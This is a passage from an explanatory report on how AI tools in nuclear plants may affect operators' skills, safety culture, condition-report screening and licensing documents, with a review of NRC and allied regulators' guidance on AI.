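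A training session can't reproduce months of uneventful supervision. Experiments on attention suggest that even motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

An AI adviser would also make simulator training harder. Training simulators closely copy one plant's control room, and Hall and colleagues note that they are hard to reconfigure. To train crews properly, a plant would have to run the same version of the AI in the simulator and update both together. The simulator would also have to reproduce the mistakes the AI makes in the plant. With clean simulated readings, the AI might perform better than it does with the plant's drifting sensors, and crews would learn to trust it too much.

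Simulators and licence exams are mainly for control room staff. Most of the AI now in American plants helps engineers and maintenance workers, who have training programmes but, unlike licensed operators, do not have to pass a yearly operating test.

### What happened when doctors worked without their AI

Some of the most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date.

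Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards (p = 0.009). The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

In the later period, the doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3% with the AI on and 22.4% with it off. Both rates were lower than before the doctors had the AI, but a comparison within the later period alone would miss that decline and suggest that the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials of these systems overstate their benefits for this reason. A nuclear plant could make the same mistake if it compared crews with and without an AI adviser after they had all grown used to it.

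The low rate with AI may also have another explanation, which is that something unrelated to skill reduced detection in all the later examinations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall in detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In a reply to critics, they said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

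Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so a change in how they paid attention seems more likely. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

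| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI's removal differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the end, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

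Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may be a habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI altogether. Even a temporary effect would be a problem in a nuclear plant, because if an AI adviser failed during a disturbance, the crew would, like the Polish doctors, be working without a tool they normally used and with no time to readjust.

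*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this explanation. At a Japanese centre where half the examination rooms had AI for three years, detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors can improve considerably in three years, which could also hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills in only one study, the Polish one.

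Some skills can be lost without harm. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors who leave detection to AI may focus more on other parts of the examination. They see a danger only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. A nuclear plant could likewise let operators lose some skills, such as looking up old event reports by hand, but not the ability to diagnose a leak from the instruments.

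### Operators who have only ever monitored

The Polish doctors and the pilots studied by Casner and colleagues had all first learned to work without automation. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. Bye asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed an AI's work will be able to step in.

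Bye offers no measurements. Studies of skill loss can't settle the question because they start with people who already have the skill. The nuclear simulator experiments don't settle it either, because they tested experienced crews over short periods.

In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Once it was removed, their detection rate was about the same as before, after adjusting for differences between individual doctors. Using the AI had apparently not made them better at finding polyps without it. Each had already done at least 100 examinations, so the trial doesn't show what would happen to a complete beginner.

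In some cases, operators may have no earlier skill to pass on. O'Hara and Higgins explain that the NRC's definition of automation no longer refers to work people used to do, because designers now create automatic functions they never expected an operator to perform.

Whether automation erodes operators' skills also affects risk calculations. Bye asks whether analysts can keep assuming that people will be able to intervene after long periods of monitoring. The error rates in THERP date from 1983, when far more of the work was manual. If new operators are less skilled, those rates may be too low.

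### Manual practice and deliberate AI failures

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to have operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support frequent practice. Casner and colleagues, however, found no significant link between how often pilots practised flying by hand and how well they did it, though with only 16 pilots they could easily have missed one.

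Practicing manual control on a running plant carries risks. The 2010 trip at Arkansas Nuclear One happened because staff failed to switch one rod control station to manual, and switching more often would create more chances for that kind of mistake. A plant could limit live practice to slow processes where mistakes have mild consequences, such as controlling the level in a storage tank, and use a simulator for the rest.

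Operators may need simpler equipment to practise diagnosis than to practise manual control. According to Bainbridge, they need an accurate simulator to learn fast reactions, but simple pictures of a control panel are enough to learn to recognise some faults. Faults that show up as changes over time need a simulator with a changing display. Casner and colleagues also think computer-based simulators could help maintain such skills. Operators could therefore practise diagnosis between their regular training weeks without occupying the full simulator.

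When the plant has an AI adviser, the crew could also record its own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This would keep operators practiced at diagnosis and preserve an independent check, but it takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The practice therefore suits slow disturbances and training sessions better than fast emergencies.

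Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", that a language model could keep operators alert by deliberately giving them good and bad advice in random order, so that they had to think about each piece. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In a working plant, someone might also act on the bad advice.

A simulator avoids the physical danger, and the instructor can tell crews in advance that some of the advice will be wrong. But the training has to be varied. In the study by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings, and those seven handled the failures no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar faults. Instructors should also include cases where the AI's advice looks odd but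 is right, or crews may learn to reject it.

### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does from moment to moment. It might take over a task when the operator is overloaded or performing badly, and return it when things are calm. With the adaptable automation in Idaho's student experiments, people instead chose when to hand over a task.

O'Hara and Higgins reviewed published studies, interviewed specialists and visited a company that was designing a nuclear plant with adaptive automation. They found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also helped operators notice and recover from automation failures, though the research on this was limited. The systems worked better when they followed etiquette similar to what crew members use with each other, for instance about when to interrupt. The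 NRC published the review as research, not as regulatory guidance.

Better performance during a task doesn't show that people keep their skills over several years. A system that returns work to operators only in calm periods would give them practice at the easy cases while it handled the hard ones, the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. Designers could reduce this problem by using the system to schedule practice as well as to relieve overload. But control would pass back and forth, and operators would have to know at every moment which tasks were theirs.

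A plant needs a way to tell whether skills are fading, whichever remedy it chooses. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. US nuclear plants could do this during their annual operating tests by switching the AI off for part of each one. Pass or fail results would be too coarse, so examiners would have to record details such as how long a crew took to reach the right diagnosis and which instruments it checked. They would need to start recording these before the AI is installed, since without earlier results they couldn't distinguish a lost skill from one the crew never had.

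## How reliance on AI could weaken safety culture

A plant's safety culture includes its staff's willingness to look for faults and to delay a restart because of one. Testing whether operators can still find a fault doesn't measure that willingness. An AI system could change it even without being connected to the reactor's controls, because plants and reactor developers already use AI to sort defect reports and draft safety documents.

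### From Chernobyl to a list of traits

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine ran an electrical test on unit 4. They let the power fall too far, pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it, and carried on with several safety systems switched off. When they pressed the shutdown button, power surged and destroyed the reactor. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident later that year. In 1991 it defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure that safety problems get the attention their importance deserves.

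INSAG at first blamed the Chernobyl accident mainly on the operators. In a 1992 revision it gave much more weight to the reactor's design, because the control rods could briefly raise power when first inserted. Designers had known of this effect since tests at another plant in 1983, but the operators did not understand the danger. INSAG therefore found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as operators.

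The idea of safety culture is older than the term. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, traces it to the reviews of the Three Mile Island accident, which found that reliable equipment was not enough when training, information and communication were poor.

In a 2011 policy statement, the NRC listed nine traits of a healthy safety culture. Leaders show by their decisions that safety comes first, and people take personal responsibility for it. Staff find and fix problems promptly, plan and control their work, and keep learning. They communicate openly, treat each other with respect, and can raise concerns without fear of punishment. The ninth trait is a questioning attitude, which means stopping to check when something looks odd, even if the procedure allows work to continue.

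Plants measure these traits partly with surveys, in which staff say how much they agree with statements such as "I can report a mistake without being punished". Surveys can reveal fear or distrust, but they are poor at revealing complacency, because people who wrongly believe their plant is safe will give it good marks. Interviews and observation of meetings help to detect the complacency that surveys miss.

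NRC inspectors look for signs of a weak safety culture instead of giving plants a culture score. When they find a violation, they record which habit contributed to it and watch for the same habit in later findings. A team also regularly examines how each plant deals with its problems by reading condition reports and asking staff whether they feel free to write them.

### Does a weak culture cause unsafe acts?

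In *SEM-based study on the impact of safety culture on unsafe behaviors*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2023) looked for a statistical link between safety culture and human error in event reports from Chinese plants. They excluded 15 reports that involved only equipment failures and checked the other 135 for 15 possible factors, from company procedures to mistakes by front-line workers. In one event, a crane driver kept lifting although it was too dark to see a colleague's hand signals. The researchers recorded a lack of questioning because the driver had not objected to where the colleague was standing.

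In their statistical model, safety culture was strongly linked to unsafe behaviour, with a coefficient of 0.68. But "safety culture" in this model includes staffing, funding and written procedures. The attitudes of the organisation's members, the factor closest to the ordinary meaning of the term, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a report contained a skill-based error such as a slip or a lapse of memory.

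Dai and colleagues also counted 3.4 hidden errors by managers, designers and others for every front-line error. The ratio depends heavily on their categories, since they looked for 11 kinds of hidden error and only four kinds of front-line error. Per category, hidden errors were about 1.25 times as common as front-line errors.

The study's main limitation is that every report involved a human error. A plant with poor procedures and no reported event would not appear in the data, so the data cannot show how much a better culture reduces errors. The researchers also judged the culture from the same reports that described the errors, and a lack of questioning is easy to see once the outcome is known.

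Comparing plants avoids some of these problems. In 2014 Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes compared survey answers from almost every US nuclear site with the sites' safety records. Sites with better scores tended to have better records at the time, but the link with later performance was less clear. The first result does not prove that culture caused the better records, because a run of breakdowns can also lower morale and survey scores. It is reasonable to believe that culture matters, but nobody can calculate how much the risk of an accident would rise if an AI made a plant's staff slightly less questioning.

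### Davis-Besse: how a plant got used to a leak

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football. Boric acid in the coolant had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten away more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the coolant. The plant's operator later found that debris could also have blocked the emergency cooling after a large leak.

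The leak had gone on for years and produced many signs.

| Sign | What the plant did |
|---|---|
| Boric acid deposits on the lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 | Blamed known leaks from joints above the lid, and removed only some of the deposits |
| Boric acid clogging the building's air coolers from 1998 | Cleaned the coolers again and again |
| Rust-coloured particles clogging the filters of radiation monitors from 1999 | Changed the filters more often and brought in extra air filters |
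| Red-brown deposits on the lid in 2000, a sign of corroding steel | Cleaned off what staff could reach and restarted the reactor |
| An NRC warning in August 2001 about cracked tubes at similar plants | Argued for a later inspection, and agreed to shut down in February 2002 |

The first explanation was reasonable, because the joints did leak. Each time the plant restarted and nothing broke, deposits on the lid seemed more normal. Staff compared the next sign with the previous year's condition, when they should have compared it with a clean lid. Extra cleaning and filter changes kept the equipment running, which removed the pressure to find the source. Engineers had proposed larger inspection openings in 1990, but managers repeatedly postponed the work. The company's own investigation concluded that management had focused on production and done the minimum to satisfy regulators.

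The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, a term from her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. It can happen without anyone making a reckless decision, and it is hard to detect from outside. The NRC, for example, had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer until workers found the hole.

### Four ways AI could weaken a safety culture

The most obvious worry is that people will ask fewer questions. Experiments show that pilots and doctors sometimes follow wrong automated advice against their own evidence, but it is conjecture that such habits would spread until a whole plant stopped questioning its AI. Stein suggests they might spread if managers under schedule pressure treat people who challenge the AI as a nuisance. Similar pressure discouraged questioning at Davis-Besse without any AI.

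People may also come to treat the absence of a warning from an AI as proof that nothing is wrong. If the tool is good, the absence of a warning is some evidence of safety, but only for the kinds of problem the tool can detect. A program trained on reports of leaking joints might miss a corroding lid. The experiments on errors of omission support this worry for individuals at a screen, but no comparable measurements exist for engineers who read AI summaries over several months.

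A third possibility is that so many people share responsibility that nobody feels responsible. The engineer might assume that the AI checked the calculation, the manager might assume that the engineer did, and the AI's supplier might say that the customer must check everything. The experiments in which teams missed as much as individuals make this plausible. The plant's owner remains legally responsible whatever software it uses, but that does not guarantee that anyone has checked the work.

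Finally, fewer people may know the work. An investor in the AI supplier Nuclearn says that one in four nuclear workers will retire in the coming years, according to VCAonline's *Company's technology is already deployed in 60+ nuclear reactors across North America*. The investor cites this as a reason to use AI, which could preserve what those workers know, but a plant could also use AI as a reason not to replace them. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a University of Wyoming chemist who is using AI to help model nuclear fuel, told Cowboy State Daily that students still learning the calculations should do them without AI. Some experiments suggest that unused skills decay, but the effect of AI on nuclear staffing is still a forecast.

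All four problems could occur together. A plant with fewer experienced engineers would have more reason to assume that nothing is wrong when the AI gives no warning, and fewer people able to question that assumption.

### AI in the corrective action programme

A US plant's corrective action programme collects workers' condition reports, ranks them and tracks the repairs. A typical plant receives 10,000 or more a year, on problems ranging from cracked pavement to unsafe operating conditions, according to *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, by the industry's trade association, NEI. A team from several departments normally decides how serious each report is and who should deal with it.

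*Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), published by the electricity research institute EPRI, explains how plants automate these decisions. Nuclearn wrote it for EPRI and describes the benefits from a seller's point of view, but is frank about the difficulties. A machine-learning model is trained on tens of thousands of old reports and the decisions people made about them. It then predicts the decision for each new report, with a confidence score. The plant accepts the prediction automatically only if the score is above a threshold, and people decide the rest.

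The threshold that saves the most money is

threshold = cost of a wrong decision / (cost of a wrong decision + saving from a right one)

If a wrong decision costs $2,400 on average and a right one saves $100, the confidence threshold is 96%. But an average can hide rare, very expensive mistakes. Davis-Besse's two-year shutdown cost its owner about $600 million. If a wrong decision cost that much, the formula would require confidence above 99.9999% before the model could close a report about rust in the filters. EPRI recommends starting with stricter thresholds than the formula gives and sending reports on some subjects, such as safety culture, to people regardless of the model's confidence.

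Early results varied. One utility's pilot model was correct about 79% of the time, which was not accurate enough to automate the decisions. Another utility ran its model beside the human team for almost two years, then let it process about 20% of reports alone, and it made no errors in ranking their severity. At a third, five or six people had met four times a week to screen about 9,000 reports a year. Its model chose the right severity 83% of the time, but the plant still dropped the meetings, and people looked mainly for recommendations that seemed wrong. The estimated cost of screening fell from $112 to $13 a report.

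The third utility's experience is the best evidence that AI can reduce collective questioning, because a regular discussion of the plant's defects disappeared. It does not show harm, since much of the discussion may have been about minor defects such as cracked pavements, and a separate management team was also reviewing the results. But such meetings can teach a maintenance manager what the chemists are seeing, and a calculation of hours saved does not include that benefit.

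A model trained on a plant's past decisions also learns the plant's repeated mistakes. If Davis-Besse had trained one in 2000, the model would have learned to treat boric acid on the reactor lid as a cleaning job. Retraining the model on its own output makes the problem worse, because each automatic decision then reinforces the earlier ones. EPRI advises plants to leave automatic decisions out of the training data. It also recommends sending a random sample of reports to human reviewers who don't know that the model has already ranked them.

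### The case of the 38,000 reports

SJF Ventures, an investor in Nuclearn, reports in *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* that in one case the company's tools automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports with 99.95% accuracy and saved over 5,600 hours of engineering time.

The arithmetic is plausible, since the automated share is about 33,000 reports and the saving works out at ten minutes each. But two tools were involved. One sorts reports and sends them to the right people. The other helps with the Maintenance Rule, an NRC requirement to check whether maintenance keeps important equipment working. For that rule, engineers ask whether a defect stopped the equipment from doing its job, and for most reports the answer is clearly no. The 87% may refer largely to this one question, so it does not show that 33,000 reports were closed without a person reading them.

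The 99.95% accuracy figure is harder to accept. EPRI puts human accuracy on most of these decisions at 95% to 99%, based on experience rather than a formal study. If the reference answers are wrong at least 1% of the time, a comparison with them can't establish an accuracy of 99.95%. Either people are much more consistent on this question, or the figure includes only errors that someone later noticed.

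Even if the 99.95% figure is accurate, about 17 of the 33,000 decisions would be wrong. Suppose, more cautiously, that one in 1,000 reports, or 33 in total, received the wrong rank. The harm would depend on which reports they were. The plant would lose a few days of work if the model ranked 33 reports of cracked pavement too high, but it could miss the only early sign of a serious leak if the model ranked one report of rust-coloured dust in a filter too low.

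Significant reports are rare, so overall accuracy is a misleading measure. At one large utility, less than 1% of some 410,000 reports were significant. If 1% of the 33,000 reports were significant, a model that ranked 33 of those 330 as minor and made no other mistakes would be 99.9% accurate but miss one significant report in ten.

Sampling would not reliably reveal the problem either. If people rechecked 5% of the 33,000 reports, they would find one or two of the 33 errors on average, and would have about an 18% chance of finding none. A plant would do better to recheck more of the reports that mention corrosion, leaks or safety equipment, and to measure how many significant reports the model misses.

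### Patterns that people miss

Manual screening does not guarantee safety. People ranked the reports at Davis-Besse, but nobody connected the ones about the coolers, the filters and the reactor lid. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* notes that manual screening is subjective and prone to error, and describes MIRACLE, an Idaho National Laboratory program that reads condition reports.

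The utility Xcel Energy uses AI to prepare for the NRC's inspections of how it handles problems. Esser (2024), in *Application of AI and Analytics for Pre-Problem Identification & Resolution Self Assessment*, explains that about ten people used to spend a week reading small samples of reports. Now the AI reviews all the reports and flags some for people to follow up.

When the signs of a problem are scattered across many reports, reading all of them is a large advantage over reading a sample. Suppose five reports out of 10,000 relate to one hidden problem, and reviewers read a random sample of 200. The chance that they see at least two of the five is about 0.4%. A program that reads all 10,000 will include all five, but it still has to recognise the connection, and it will also suggest many connections that mean nothing.

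This use seems much better for safety culture than automatic closure, because it gives people new questions to ask instead of removing occasions for asking them. The two uses compete for money, since the savings come mostly from closure. EPRI says some plants will choose to spend the saved time discussing their most serious reports. A plant that did so might end up with a stronger habit of questioning than before.

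### Stein's argument about slow reviews

Engineers also write and check long safety analyses, and a regulator may spend years reviewing an application for a new reactor. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group that supports nuclear power, argues that such work has its own version of automation bias. Slow review does offer protections, because reviewers have time to think, several people check the same material, and everyone has to give reasons in writing.

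Each of these protections can remain in place but stop being effective. Reviewers who have found an AI reliable for two years may stop opening the documents it summarizes. If the AI always does the routine checks, staff lose practice at them. Several layers of review add little if they all rely on the same AI output. A written justification doesn't show that the reviewer assessed the issue independently if they copied the AI's reasoning into it. Stein mainly asks whether anyone will notice when the AI makes an error.

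The results could look good while the danger grew. Suppose, for example, that a large set of safety documents contains 100 serious flaws, 90 of a kind familiar to the AI and 10 of a kind new to it. Reviewers working alone find 70% of each kind. The AI finds 80% of the familiar flaws and none of the new ones, and the reviewers then look for what remains.

| Who checks | Familiar flaws missed | Unfamiliar flaws missed | Total missed |
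|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| AI, then reviewers who check as carefully as before | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| AI, then reviewers who find only 20% of what remains | 14 | 8 | 22 |

With careless reviewers, the total still falls from 30 to 22, so managers would see an improvement. But the reviewers now miss eight of the ten unfamiliar flaws instead of three, and nobody has experience with those.

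Stein proposes that, for the most important conclusions, a qualified reviewer should form a judgement before seeing the AI's. Staff should do some reviews without AI, one named person should answer for each decision, and every AI finding should link to its source. Organisations should also track how often reviewers change the AI's conclusions and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The number of planted errors caught is the better measure, because reviewers will also make fewer changes if the AI improves.

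The argument is mostly a forecast. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited, because few reviewers yet use AI on a large scale, and draws instead on evidence from medicine, aviation and the military. Many of the experiments in those fields lasted hours and tested individuals, so they support the argument's starting point better than its claims about how institutions behave over several years.

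### Khlaaf and Guerra's case against AI in licensing

Khlaaf and Guerra go further and oppose any use of generative AI to write licensing documents. In their view, suppliers misunderstand what the documents are for. An applicant writes a safety analysis so that the people responsible for a plant's risks come to understand and control them. If AI writes it, those people may not gain that understanding. They add that handing over an organisation's knowledge, accountability and learning from incidents to AI is the opposite of safety culture.

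They also argue that a language model can produce text that looks compliant but contains subtle errors, and that automation bias makes these errors hard even for experts to see. Checking the text properly might take longer than writing it. They cite NASA researchers who reviewed proposals for using language models in safety arguments and found no solid evidence that the models could do this work, or that the checking would cost less.

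Their figures on accuracy are the weakest part of the case. They contrast leading models' scores of below 50% on a test of short factual questions with reliability rates of 95% to 99% for nuclear systems. The test dates from 2024, used questions chosen to be hard for models, and gave them no documents to consult. A score on such a test is not comparable with the reliability of a pump, and current models are far better. The prediction about slow checking rests partly on a study of early 2025 tools, in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower.

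The argument about understanding does not depend on those numbers, and an accident outside the nuclear industry supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. A public inquiry found that the contractor preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the type was safe because of its long record, treated the work as a paperwork exercise, and missed the dangers that led to the fire. No AI was involved, so the case shows both that a safety document can fail when the people who sign it haven't thought through the risks and that human authorship doesn't ensure that they have.

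AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* asks the US government to prohibit generative AI in nuclear permitting. The demand comes from supporters of nuclear power, including Khlaaf and Guerra, according to AI Now Institute's *power companies are using ai to build nuclear power plants*. Guerra says nuclear energy is safe "because we make it safe", through careful licensing and learning from failures.

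### The case for AI in licensing

Developers and laboratories reply that people stay in charge and that AI makes them more thorough. Stephen Streiffer, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that AI helps regulators and builders make sure the safety analysis has no gaps, while people do the final validation. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI gets a document "between 70 and 90% of the way there" but that the expert has to examine it and remains responsible. Harter added that the time saved on drafting can go into developing and testing safety measures.

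The best-known demonstration involved the US Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and a start-up called Everstar. According to fissionstack's *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, Everstar's system took one day to turn an existing preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages equivalent to parts of an NRC licence application, work that takes a human team four to six weeks. An expert then reviewed the result.

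The task was to convert an analysis that people had already done, a much smaller step than analysing a new reactor. Khlaaf and Guerra's objection is weaker here, because the people who wrote the original may already have the necessary understanding. The benefit also depends on the review. If an expert can properly check 20 pages a day, reviewing 208 pages takes about ten working days, and the whole job still takes about half as long as before. If managers expect the review to be as fast as the drafting, the expert has a little over two minutes a page.

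The United States now allows at most 18 months for licensing commercial reactor designs, according to Nuclear News' *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). A deadline like this makes AI more attractive and leaves less time for careful checking.

A ban seems too broad because it would also rule out using AI to search a human-written analysis for gaps. That use could make the review more demanding. Khlaaf and Guerra's test is still useful for each application. The people who will run the plant should be able to explain and defend its safety analysis without the AI. If they can't, the document isn't ready, however few errors it contains. Developers could strengthen their case by planting errors in AI drafts and publishing how many the experts caught.

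### No study has followed a plant before and after

No published study appears to have tracked a nuclear plant's safety culture before and after the plant introduced AI. Claims that AI will erode or strengthen that culture are therefore untested.

Researchers could study whether reliance on AI weakens safety culture largely with existing data, because plants already run culture surveys and keep every condition report. They could compare plants that adopt AI early with similar plants that adopt it later, and measure how many reports each worker writes, how many concern small defects, and how long problems stay hidden before someone reports them. They would have to rank a sample of reports by hand throughout the study, using the same rules. Otherwise, they could mistake a change in the AI's labels for a change in the culture.

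The chance to measure safety culture before plants adopt AI is disappearing. SJF Ventures says about half of the US nuclear fleet already uses Nuclearn's tool for condition reports. Those plants could partly reconstruct their earlier safety culture from old reports and surveys, but they can no longer ask workers what they would have questioned before the software arrived.

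## What nuclear regulators ask of AI systems

A regulator could require plants to measure operators' skills and safety culture before installing AI. So far, regulators have mostly published non-binding advice on AI.

### Binding rules and guidance

In the United States, a plant's owner must obey the NRC's regulations and the conditions in its licence. The agency's regulatory guides describe methods that NRC staff will accept for meeting those regulations, but an owner can propose a different method and try to justify it.

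The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI* explains that the agency looks at how a plant uses AI in activities it already regulates, rather than regulating AI as a standalone technology. The NRC could therefore closely review a plant's use of a language model to advise reactor operators, but not its use of the same model to search old reports.

### The four categories of the 2024 paper

In a joint paper published in September 2024, the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI does on its own. The paper creates no requirements and, according to its disclaimer, is not guidance either.

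| | AI informs or assists human decisions | AI decides, with or without human supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Owners may have the most freedom to use AI | Owners have to maintain the AI so that its performance doesn't decline, and people have less time to respond to faults |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | People must check the output thoroughly, for instance when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system | The AI must work properly, or a more robust system must limit the harm, for instance when AI optimises control or protection |

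When a failure could be serious, uses of AI differ mainly in whether people have time to check its output. Engineers can spend a week reviewing an AI's maintenance plan for an emergency pump, but they can't review each control rod movement before it happens.

The three regulators attach no numbers to the categories, and an owner can misjudge where a system belongs. The turbine maintenance tool in their hypothetical case seemed to have little to do with safety until its advice caused extra reactor trips. A new use can also change the category. In the regulators' example, a camera system has learned to spot fires in an ordinary building, and a plant then wants to use it in a room full of safety equipment. Conditions there may differ, so the original tests may not show how well the system works there.

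Engineering standards call for the simplest technology that suits a task, because engineers can analyse the failures of simple systems more completely. The regulators conclude that AI may be the wrong choice where something simpler would do, and that some uses would be very hard to justify. They are more open to AI where the benefit clearly exceeds the possible harm. For example, AI could take over dangerous work in a glove box, a sealed box for handling radioactive material. The risk of the AI damaging the box may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose.

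The paper also covers the people who work with AI. Reactor operators trust their gauges because gauges are reliable and a faulty one is usually easy to spot. With an AI, they may second-guess every decision or stop checking. The regulators suggest displays that show how uncertain the AI is, and alarms that sound when its performance becomes doubtful. Crews should practise taking over from the AI and learn how to restore it afterwards.

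They also advise plants to consider setting a minimum qualification for jobs that AI assists and keeping enough trained people as back-up. On safety culture, they ask how a plant will confirm that the AI's decisions put safety first. If monitoring reveals a problem with the culture, the plant could adjust the AI or give some of its tasks back to people.

These are sensible requests, but the paper includes no test of whether a plant has met them. An owner could set a minimum qualification by requiring every engineer to hold a degree, but that wouldn't show whether they can still do the work without AI.

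### The NRC's search for gaps in its own rules

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment of whether its rules could accommodate AI. The assessment covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and the NRC describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient".

The Southwest Research Institute in Texas reviewed the guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute's researchers asked whether a plant could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow it, and whether it gave reviewers enough help to evaluate the AI. They found possible gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, and sorted the gaps into eight groups. Five of these groups bear on control, testing or human action.

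| Subject | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| Manual actions | Guides assume that a person does tasks that an AI could do |
| Tests before operation | AI in a safety system would need full testing, including of software malfunctions and of whether it fails safely |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | Guides assume that people do the regular checks; this group contains the most guides |
| Safety software | Existing guides also suit AI, but may need additions |
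| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether training should cover only the controls that people still operate, and whether AI needs a switch that hands control to operators |

The training gap matters most for operators' skills. If crews trained only on the controls they still operated, they would get no practice at the tasks they would have to take over when the AI failed, and a handover switch would be of little use.

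The regulations conflict with AI less often than the guides do, because most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must take it. A few are stricter. For example, owners must use physics-based models to analyse emergency core cooling, so a model learned purely from data would not be acceptable.

This makes "generally sufficient" a weaker finding than it sounds. A regulation that doesn't mention people may allow an AI to do a task, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the AI does it well.

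The institute recommended new guides on problems common to many uses of AI, such as data quality and testing for rare events. It also wanted designs that recognise inputs very different from the training data, detect abnormal outputs and stop errors from spreading. Such checks would catch an extreme reading but probably miss a slowly drifting sensor.

### New guidance and new rules for advanced reactors

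An NRC working group then considered nine options for addressing the gaps, which Dennis (2025) presented in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group preferred guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. It was less keen on writing new regulations, revising the guides one by one, relying on industry standards or changing nothing.

The group recommended starting with specific uses, such as online monitoring of equipment, and choosing a suitable document for each. Dennis noted that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. Early meetings and draft reports had helped in the meantime.

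The NRC held another public workshop on AI in September 2026. Following an executive order that month, the agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers the same technologies.

The binding rules changed more with Part 53, a new set of licensing regulations for nuclear plants. Applicants can use it or the older Parts 50 and 52, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

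Part 53 divides plants into two classes, defined in eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (2026), part of the US government's online text of federal regulations. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant is, broadly, one whose design can handle accidents without operators' help. Every other plant is "interaction-dependent" and needs operators whom the NRC licenses individually. Self-reliant plants can instead use "generally licensed" operators, who qualify through the plant's own programme under a licence that covers them as a group.

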